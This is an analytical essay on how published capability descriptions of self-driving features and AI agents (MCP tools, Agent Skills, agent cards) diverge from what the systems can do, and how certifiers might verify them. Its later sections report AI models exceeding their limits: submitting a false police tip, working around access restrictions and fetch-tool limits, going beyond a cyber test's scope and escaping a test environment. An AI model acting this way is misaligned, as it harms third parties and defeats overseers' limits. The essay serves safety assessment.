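A driving feature's automation level depends on the role its maker designed it for, so testers can't measure it on a track. A prototype with a safety driver at the wheel is Level 4 if the company is developing it to drive by itself. Another car could make the same journey equally well and still be Level 2 because its maker intends the driver to stay in charge.

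California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles apply only to Level 3 and above. Companies covered by the rules must report every crash on public roads, even those that happen while a person is driving, and the state publishes the reports, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). In late 2020 Tesla began a trial of City Streets, part of the package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the feature was Level 2, which kept the trial outside these rules.

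Tesla gave two reasons for classifying its "Full Self-Driving" software as Level 2. In a November 2020 letter, it listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December, it added that it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system", as quoted by The Deep Dive. The DDT, or "dynamic driving task", covers steering, braking and watching the road, so even the final version would stay at Level 2.

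Under SAE's definition, this reasoning is sound if Tesla described its intentions accurately. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had cast doubt on that by predicting Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere, by the end of 2021. The DMV raised this on a call with Tesla in March 2021. According to the DMV's notes, copied in the forum thread *Elon’s tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ*, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, CJ Moore, said the prediction didn't match engineering reality. By then the trial had 824 cars, 753 of them with employees, and had covered more than 153,000 miles. Tesla was about to expand it to around 1,600 cars.

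Under the rules, the weaknesses listed in the letter supported the lighter classification, because a system that can't recognise an ambulance clearly needs a driver. This is odd, because drivers were using that system on public streets, so the same weaknesses were also a good reason to collect crash reports.

California state senator Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV for its assessment of Tesla's trial and whether it endangered the public. In January 2022 the DMV was reconsidering whether Tesla's software belonged under its autonomous-vehicle rules. In December 2025 it ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The ruling did not change the software's Level 2 classification, and in effect supported Tesla's claim that its cars needed a driver.

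Federal regulators could act even if Tesla's software was below Level 3. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 or more automated systems. In February 2023 Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars after the agency found that the software could, for example, drive straight from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely at a stop sign.

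### What exposed each problem, and when

| Case | What the maker told the regulator | What exposed the problem | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | MCAS was an addition to an existing system | A fatal crash, followed by the FAA's first detailed review | Nearly three years after the redesign |
| Volkswagen | A list of devices that omitted the defeat device | Independent measurements on the road | About six years after sales began, and another year for an admission |
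| Tesla | City Streets was a Level 2 feature | Public attention led the DMV to reconsider, but it has not ruled the classification wrong | Just over a year after Tesla's first letter |

These cases, like the settlements with defence contractors, can't show how often manufacturers' descriptions mislead regulators. Aviation's overall safety record is excellent even though authorities delegate much of their work to manufacturers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

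The FAA came closest to catching its problem early, because its test pilots flew the redesigned system before certification. But nobody made sure that the engineers reviewing the safety assessment learned of the change. A tester could likewise discover that the electricity supplier's AI agent can issue refunds, but this will prevent little harm if the finding goes into a report and nobody reconsiders which tests to run.

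On-road testing exposed Volkswagen because it measured the cars' emissions without relying on the company's list. Measurement would not have settled the dispute over Tesla, since Tesla and its critics could have agreed on everything the cars did and still disagreed about their level of automation. AI developers can make similar claims about human control. A supplier might declare that its agent only drafts replies and that staff are responsible for sending them. If staff approve hundreds of drafts an hour without reading them, the declaration still describes what the supplier intended, but customers receive whatever the agent writes.

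## How closely do published descriptions of AI agents match what the agents can do?

Many AI agents and tools already come with descriptions that other software can read, and a tester could copy these into a capability profile instead of sending the developer a form. But the descriptions are mostly meant to help models and users choose a tool, and hardly anyone checks them. In the best-validated large study so far, about one tool description in nine didn't match the code. For Agent Skills, a popular kind of add-on, more than three-quarters of the tool lists didn't match.

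### Descriptions of tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. To let agents use a service, such as a billing database, a developer writes a program called an *MCP server*, which offers one or more tools. Each tool has a name, a list of the inputs it accepts and usually a description in ordinary language. The model selects which tool to call based on this information, without access to the server's code.

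The server's developer can add *annotations*, which are hints about how a tool behaves. Four of them cover whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A post on the official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog suggests that a trusted server's tool might run without asking the user if it is marked read-only, but would need confirmation if it is marked destructive. By default, a tool with no hints counts as able to change and destroy data. This is safer than Canada's rule of giving unknown answers the lowest score.

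Nothing in MCP checks the descriptions or hints against the code. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires software that connects to a server to treat the server's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The user or tester has to decide which servers to trust. Even an honest developer can forget to update a hint when the code changes.

### Agent cards and Agent Skills

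Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google contributed to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different organisations work together. The organisation that runs an agent publishes an *agent card*, a file with the agent's web address, the tasks it offers to do and login instructions. Unlike the agent cards in AIUC-1, an A2A card doesn't have to list tools or permissions. The electricity supplier might accurately list "answer questions about bills" on its card and leave out that the agent can issue refunds.

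A2A doesn't check that a card is accurate. The publisher can sign the card so that others can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed card can still be wrong. The protocol's sample code comes with guidance for developers to treat any outside agent's card as untrusted input.

An *Agent Skill* is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent uses to do a task such as extracting tables from PDF files. It works with the files, accounts and connections the agent already has, and doesn't make the underlying model more capable. The skill's author writes a file that begins with a short manifest, in which only a name and a description are required.

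The manifest also has an optional "allowed-tools" field. Li, Wu and colleagues point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (April 2026) that the specification doesn't define how software should enforce it. Anthropic's Claude Code uses the list when deciding what to permit, but the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. The same Agent Skill can therefore have different access depending on which software loads it. Official advice to users is to "only install Skills from trusted sources".

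The field's name is misleading too. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field lists tools that can run without asking the user, and that the agent can still use unlisted tools. A tester who assumed the agent could use only the listed tools would drop tests for things it can still do.

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on that OpenAI introduced in 2023, could perform only the operations listed in their manifests, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. But writing one required programming knowledge, and plugins couldn't handle complex, multi-step procedures. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Agent Skills are much easier to write, partly because authors don't have to specify in advance everything the agent may do.

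### How often tool descriptions are wrong

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, compared the code of 10,240 MCP servers with their README files and manifests, using a language model to identify the functions in each. In 1,393 servers, nearly 14%, the documents covered less than 80% of what the code did. The study excluded functions that a document mentioned but the code lacked, so all of these mismatches are omissions from the documents.

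A threshold of 80% is too lenient for choosing tests. If a server had ten functions and its documents left out only the one that makes payments, it would count as mostly matching. Another 3,544 servers had smaller gaps like this, so about 48% of the servers had some mismatch. Li, Ma and colleagues report no test of their detector's accuracy, so both percentages are uncertain.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual tools and tested its detector for mismatches between a tool's description and its code. The study collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of the tools had a description to compare with the code. The detector asked a language model two separate questions about each pair, whether the description and code agreed and whether they disagreed, and used a third query to settle any conflict. It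 flagged 1,907 tools, or 11% of those with descriptions. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, so an agent connected to three randomly chosen servers would have roughly a 73% chance of having access to a flagged tool.

The most common error was claiming too much, which accounted for 35% of the mismatches. Undeclared side effects, such as altering files or sending data elsewhere, were the main fault in 25%, or just under 3% of all the tools with descriptions. Claiming too much may seem harmless to a tester, since it usually leads to an unnecessary test. But developers also claimed safeguards that their tools didn't have, and a tester who copies such a claim into a profile may drop a test because of it. These four cases from the two studies suggest which tests could go missing:

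| What the description or documents stated | What the code could do | Test that a tester might omit | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a trading platform, with no mention of orders | Submit and cancel orders | Unauthorised trades | Li, Ma and colleagues |
| A read-only connection to GitHub | Change users' information | Unauthorised changes | Li, Ma and colleagues |
| The user must approve each order on an exchange | Submit the order without asking | Trades without approval | Shi and colleagues |
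| PDF files are converted on the user's own computer | Upload the files to an outside service | Leaks of confidential documents | Shi and colleagues |

Shi and colleagues checked the detector on 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the unflagged tools had one. From this they calculate that the detector finds 97% of mismatches, but that figure is too high for the full dataset, where unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If the same error rates hold there, the detector correctly found about 1,830 mismatches and missed about 380, which means it caught about 83% of them and about 13% of all the tools have mismatches. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five misses.

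Shi and colleagues also rebuilt the detector that Li, Ma and colleagues had used, and it found only 90 of 197 confirmed mismatches. That detector wasn't meant to catch exaggerated claims, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but the result suggests that the earlier study also missed some omissions.

Much of the mismatch is probably due to carelessness. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, found that 3,449 gave wrong meanings for tools' inputs and 3,093 didn't describe what their tools return. Errors also cluster by server. In the study by Shi and colleagues, 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so a tester who finds one wrong description should be suspicious of every other tool on the same server.

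### What Agent Skills leave out

Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 Agent Skills from two online marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. A language model read all the files in each one and listed what they would let an agent do, such as run commands or connect to the internet. Of the 6,061 with a readable manifest, only 770 (13%) declared any tools. Among these 770 declarations:

- 300 left out something the files could do;
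- 147 listed something the files didn't need;
- 157 did both;
- 166 matched.

In total, 59% understated what the files could do. The most common omissions were running commands and connecting to the internet, and leaving either out of a profile could cause important tests to be skipped. The 59% doesn't count access to passwords and other credentials, because the format has no field for it that software can check. About 13% of all Agent Skills in the study showed signs of such access.

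The field is only for tools that should run without confirmation, so an author who leaves a tool off hasn't made a false statement, and a tester would be wrong to treat the list as a full inventory. Declarations also understated the files far more often on ClawHub (88%) than on skillsmp (31%), so the combined figure is a poor guide to what a tester would find on a third marketplace.

These results are less well validated than those of Shi and colleagues. Several of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside has evaluated it. The team read 140 Agent Skills in full, but to look for malicious ones the scanner had missed, not to check its lists of capabilities. Running the Agent Skills in an isolated environment gave the results some support. Of those that declared tools, 91 were seen using a capability that the format can express, and 54 of these used one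 they hadn't declared. However, most of the runs had no control, so some of this activity may have come from the agent itself.

*SkillConsist* (2026) could help researchers test detectors of this kind. It provides 633 human-reviewed Agent Skills, with 442 marked inconsistencies between declared and actual behaviour. One Agent Skill may contain several inconsistencies, so these figures don't show what share of the Skills had any.

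An accurate declaration can also describe access that an add-on shouldn't have. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 Agent Skills, almost 10%, did or collected more than the user's task required. An accurate profile would help a tester notice this but wouldn't fix it.

### What developers publish about whole agents

Tool descriptions and manifests cover only parts of an agent, so a tester could turn to the developer's public documents to learn about the whole agent, including its safeguards. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers had published by the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as its tools, its memory, which actions need approval, and whether it runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment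 that limits the damage it can do.

No public information was found for 135 (56%) of the 240 entries on safety, such as those on sandboxing, guardrails and outside testing. Of the other 1,110 entries, which include those on tools, only 92 (8%) lacked it. Developers therefore publish much more about what their agents do than about how they contain and test them. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

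The missing information matters for choosing tests because a declared safeguard can remove a risk from the list, as the isolated container did for ARC's Researcher. A tester who reads a similar claim on a form will often have no public document to check it against.

Staufer and colleagues relied on what developers had published and did not test the agents, so the information in a completed entry may be wrong. Where an entry is empty, the safeguard or test may still exist, but the developer may not have published it. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments on only four agents.

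### Changes after approval

A description can be accurate when someone approves a tool and wrong soon afterwards. Li, Wu and colleagues found that a user's approval of an Agent Skill applies to the skill as a whole, not to a particular version of its contents. If its author later rewrites the instructions, the approval still holds in every future session. A certifier could avoid this problem by recording which version it tested and treating any other version as untested.

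In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 to see how often servers change. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or web address. About 41% had made at least one change without altering any identifier, usually by rewriting the description. These included 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed a server when it moves. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine.

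The 51% figure understates how stable descriptions usually are, because it leaves out servers with only one version and counts any rewording as a change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed 19,099 servers over 89 days and found that only 3.3% changed their description text within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers observed repeatedly never changed their entry.

A certifier who rechecked only the servers that had changed often in the past would miss most of the new changes, even though changes are concentrated in a few servers. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later.

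Registry entries can also stay the same while the tools change, because the registry doesn't record individual tool definitions. Fixing a server's version doesn't guarantee that its tools will behave as before either. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed although the version numbers stayed the same. A changed response may reflect new data rather than a new capability. But three of the seven changed after someone reinstalled the same version, perhaps because a component the server relied on had changed.

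Agent Skills have the same weakness. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of them relied on other software, and 99% of these didn't specify an exact version for at least one component. The maker of that component could change what the Agent Skill does without the Skill's author editing anything.

The electricity supplier's profile could go out of date in a similar way. Suppose its agent connects to an MCP server run by the company that makes the billing software. When the tester examines the agent, the server offers only a tool for looking up bills. A month later, the billing company adds one for crediting customers' accounts. Software that connects to an MCP server usually fetches the current list of tools automatically, so the agent could start issuing credits the next day unless the supplier has restricted which tools it may use. The profile would then be wrong even though the supplier's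 developer had changed nothing.

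## What can an AI system do that its developer did not know to declare?

Even if the supplier fixes the list of tools its agent may use, a newer model may do things with those tools that the old one couldn't. Any model may also be capable of more than its testers have found, and an agent may use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody expected. In 2026, all three surprised organisations that know far more about AI models than an ordinary vendor does.

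### A new model with the same tools

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently. The same improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws in software also made it better at exploiting them.

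Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned a flaw into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release.

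OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This makes the problem worse for certifiers, because more than one company's models had gained the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some sceptics cite the result as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated, and it is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

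AISI measures this ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI had planted a route for attackers. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no planted route. It published the first results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. The two newer OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

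| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to break in | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Most of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. So even AISI, which built the network and had experts review its design, was wrong about the models' access.

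Because of these conditions, the test can't show whether the public version of either Astra model could break into a real company unnoticed. The comparison between models is more reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantages and still failed. GPT-6 Astra also did better in a separate test by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the same set.

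Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its computers. The agent can read system logs and run commands on the internal network, and a certifier tested it in August, when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the autumn the company switches to GPT-6 Astra. Every entry in the agent's profile about tools, accounts and data is still true. But the certifier chose tests for an agent that couldn't have broken into a well-defended network, and the new one might be able to if its safeguards failed.

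Under some scoping rules, the change of model would go unnoticed. Singapore's ARC framework would add no risks to the list, and under AIUC-1 the company would approve the new model itself.

A model's name may not be precise enough either. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control range that no model had completed before. A profile that identified the model only as "Claude Mythos Preview" would have been correct for both versions.

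### Does new skill really appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether skills appear abruptly as models grow or whether the scoring only makes it look that way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, and making them several times larger barely helped until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

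Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that gets none. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

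The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has *L* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

*p^L*

For a task of 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, steady improvement in *p* gives these results:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
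| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A tester who recorded only finished attacks would see almost nothing at 80% or 90% and then a sudden danger, while one who counted completed steps would see the skill growing. AISI reported a similar pattern on the real range in April. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten.

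Later work has supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So scoring probably doesn't explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even when the underlying improvement is smooth, because the score also depends on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer.

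Developers can sometimes forecast a skill before it appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the skill show up earlier. From this they could predict, in some cases, whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill. But the method requires a series of related models and a particular task to look for. A company that buys access to a finished model doesn't have the series and usually has no reason to suspect the task.

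A new skill can surprise a certifier whether it appears abruptly or grows smoothly. If it appears abruptly, the certifier can't predict it from the old model's results. If it grows smoothly, the certifier can predict it only by measuring partial success and knowing how much of it would be dangerous. Most tests of a deployed agent record whether something harmful happened, such as an unauthorised refund, and not how close the agent came. AISI does measure partial progress by counting steps, and it has tracked hacking skill since 2023. Yet Constantin reports that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

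### How hard the tester tried

A developer can also miss a skill the model already has. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Differences in elicitation can change a score almost as much as switching to a new model.

The simplest way to draw more capability out of a model is to let it work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, varied how much text a model could read and write while attacking a cyber range. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. The person running the model needed a bigger budget but no extra expertise. At the lower limit, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of a cyber range called The Last Ones, so a tester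 who stopped there would have seriously underestimated it.

Repeated attempts help too. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open model a set of real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each, where one success was enough. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts, so many were probably beyond it however often it tried. For the rest, a single attempt was a poor guide to what the model could do.

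Tools can affect how well a model performs even when they give it no new access. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-agent (2024), a set of commands that makes it easier for a model to search and edit code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of 300 programming problems with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. A capability profile would list code editing and command execution in both cases.

Further training can have a similar effect with little computing power. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues raised an open model's score on a hacking benchmark by more than 40% of its starting value, using the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip. Anyone who can download a model can do this after its developer has finished testing.

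These gains also weaken legal thresholds based on computation. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving finished models and estimated that most of them raised performance on a relevant benchmark as much as using over five times the training computation would. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but with a fivefold gain it could perform on some tasks like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵.

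Most of these studies used programming or hacking tasks, where extra attempts help because a computer can check which one worked. The gains may be smaller in customer service, where an agent that writes five drafts has no such check to identify the best one. Still, when a developer declares that a model can't do something, this usually means that nobody got the model to do it with the effort they made. OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence when it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. According to Thesis9, AISI describes its results for GPT-5.6 Sol as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the model might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more text or different prompts.

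A vendor has little reason to search thoroughly for its agent's capabilities, since a more thorough search costs money and may lead to more tests. Its customers may then search more thoroughly without meaning to. The vendor might spend a week looking, while thousands of users try the agent on their own problems for months.

### Permitted actions that nobody planned

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page gave no description of the killer.

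Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the list had evidently thought about how an agent might cause harm on the web, but an invented witness statement doesn't clearly fall under any of the bans.

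The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised the company for the delay. Anthropic took weeks to notice what the model had done, even though it had the model, the instructions and a record of the model's actions.

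The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company found that Claude models had also

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages.

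Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal and described most of them as "persistence", meaning that the model couldn't finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The link-shortening cases are the most awkward for someone filling in a profile, because a developer who declared the fetch tool's limits would have described its settings correctly, but the model could get around them.

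The more access an AI system has, the more it can do that its developer did not anticipate. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in all. It explained in August 2026 that it had enabled internet access to give the models the same resources as a capable human attacker. In nine of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

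After looking at the prompts AISI had published, the security expert Bruce Schneier said the AI had gone "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions", as quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The police tip fits the same description. In both cases, people had relied on the model to infer limits they hadn't written down, as a human contractor usually would.

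In four other incidents, the people running the tests were wrong about what the models could access. The prompts described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One outside partner had built all four tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed a set of records from other tests that had also had internet access. The fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

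These incidents show that finding out what a system can reach may take a lot of work. Anthropic needed logs of what the models had done, because the description of the test was false. A small vendor without such logs might never have found out.

Skill can also change access, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident in July. For most agents it is reasonable to treat access and skill as separate parts of a profile, since an agent that can't break through a restriction has only the access its developer gives it. But a model that is good enough at hacking may be able to reach systems that aren't on its list of permissions. The maintenance agent, for example, might use its command line to get into payroll files that no administrator had given it access to.

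An agent can go beyond its declared purpose even without tools. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, on medical scenarios. US law treats some software that advises on diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, which needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had not authorised any large language model for this use, but both models readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device.

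A study of two models from 2024 or earlier can't show how often today's products do this, and developers have since changed how their models handle health questions. Its point about purpose is still sound. A customer might tell the electricity supplier's agent that she can't pay her bill and ask how long she could safely manage without her electric breathing machine. The developer declared an agent for billing questions, so nobody would have tested its medical advice, but the underlying model would probably answer her.

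### What a more honest form would have caught

Nobody needed to lie for any of this to happen, so asking for more honesty would have changed little by itself. What matters is whether the people responsible knew the relevant fact beforehand and whether a form would have asked for it:

| What happened | What they could have declared | Would this have led to the right test? |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model could break into a hardened network | That the model had changed | Only if the scoping rule requires new tests for a new model |
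| More time or better tools brought out a hidden skill | How much effort they had put into looking | Probably not |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | That it could submit forms on public websites | Quite possibly |
| Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of AISI's test | That it had internet access | Quite possibly |
| Models in a supposedly offline test reached real systems | Nothing useful, because they believed the models were offline | No |
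| OpenAI's models left their test environment | The limits that were supposed to contain them | No |
| General-purpose chatbots gave device-like medical advice | That users could ask about anything | Quite possibly |

The three cases marked "quite possibly" depend on the profile including better questions. For the chatbots, "What can users get it to talk about?" would have pointed towards medicine, while a truthful answer to "What is the system for?" would have been unhelpful. "Can it send anything to people outside the organisation?" covers tip forms even if nobody thinks of the police. A tester would still need some imagination, because an agent with a browser can fill in millions of different forms, and a yes on the profile doesn't show which ones matter.

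Questions about skill are less useful because a developer can truthfully answer "not that we know of". It would be better to ask for facts the developer has, such as the exact version of the model, the date it last changed, and how many attempts and how much computation went into testing it. The electricity supplier could answer the first two from its records. The people running Anthropic's offline tests would have written "no internet access" on even the most detailed form.

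## How can a declaration be checked, and which tests should not depend on it?

A certifier can replace some of a vendor's answers with evidence from the system itself, and can run some tests whatever the answers are. Five remedies are available, and they narrow different gaps between the declared profile and the true one:

| Remedy | Gaps it narrows | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
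| Build the profile from credentials, code and logs | Access that the developer withheld, misunderstood or didn't know about | Assessors' time, and entry to internal systems | Skill |
| Block any access that the profile doesn't list | Undeclared access of every kind, including access added later | Broken features and upkeep | Skill, and misuse of permitted access |
| Run a common minimum of tests on every system | All four causes, but only for fairly common failures | Tests on systems that didn't need them | Rare or unusual failures |
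| Run random tests outside the declared scope | Access or skill that the developer withheld or didn't know about | Many tests that find nothing | Anything the tests can't reach |
| State which changes void the profile | Changes after someone wrote the profile | Repeated testing | Errors that were there from the start |

### Building the profile from evidence

An assessor can easily find the electricity supplier's refund permission by checking the settings of the agent's billing account. Account settings show what an agent is allowed to do, network rules show which systems it can connect to, code shows what its tools contain, and logs show what it has done. An assessor needs several of these sources because, for example, the logs would show nothing about refunds until the agent issued one.

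*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard profile that a bank would keep for each agent it deploys. Every important entry carries a label for its source: a measurement, the deployed configuration, a signed document, a named person's statement, or nothing. Software compiles the first version from the bank's settings and documents and flags conflicts between them. For example, if a policy allows an agent only to read data but its login can also change the data, the profile records the conflict. The proposal is a working draft and has not yet been tried on real deployments.

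Some entries describe what people do, such as the supplier's claim that staff send every reply. Hsu and colleagues would check such a claim against the approval log. If reviewers approve every draft within seconds and without edits, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. An assessor can also add harmless but wrong proposals to the queue, stop them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

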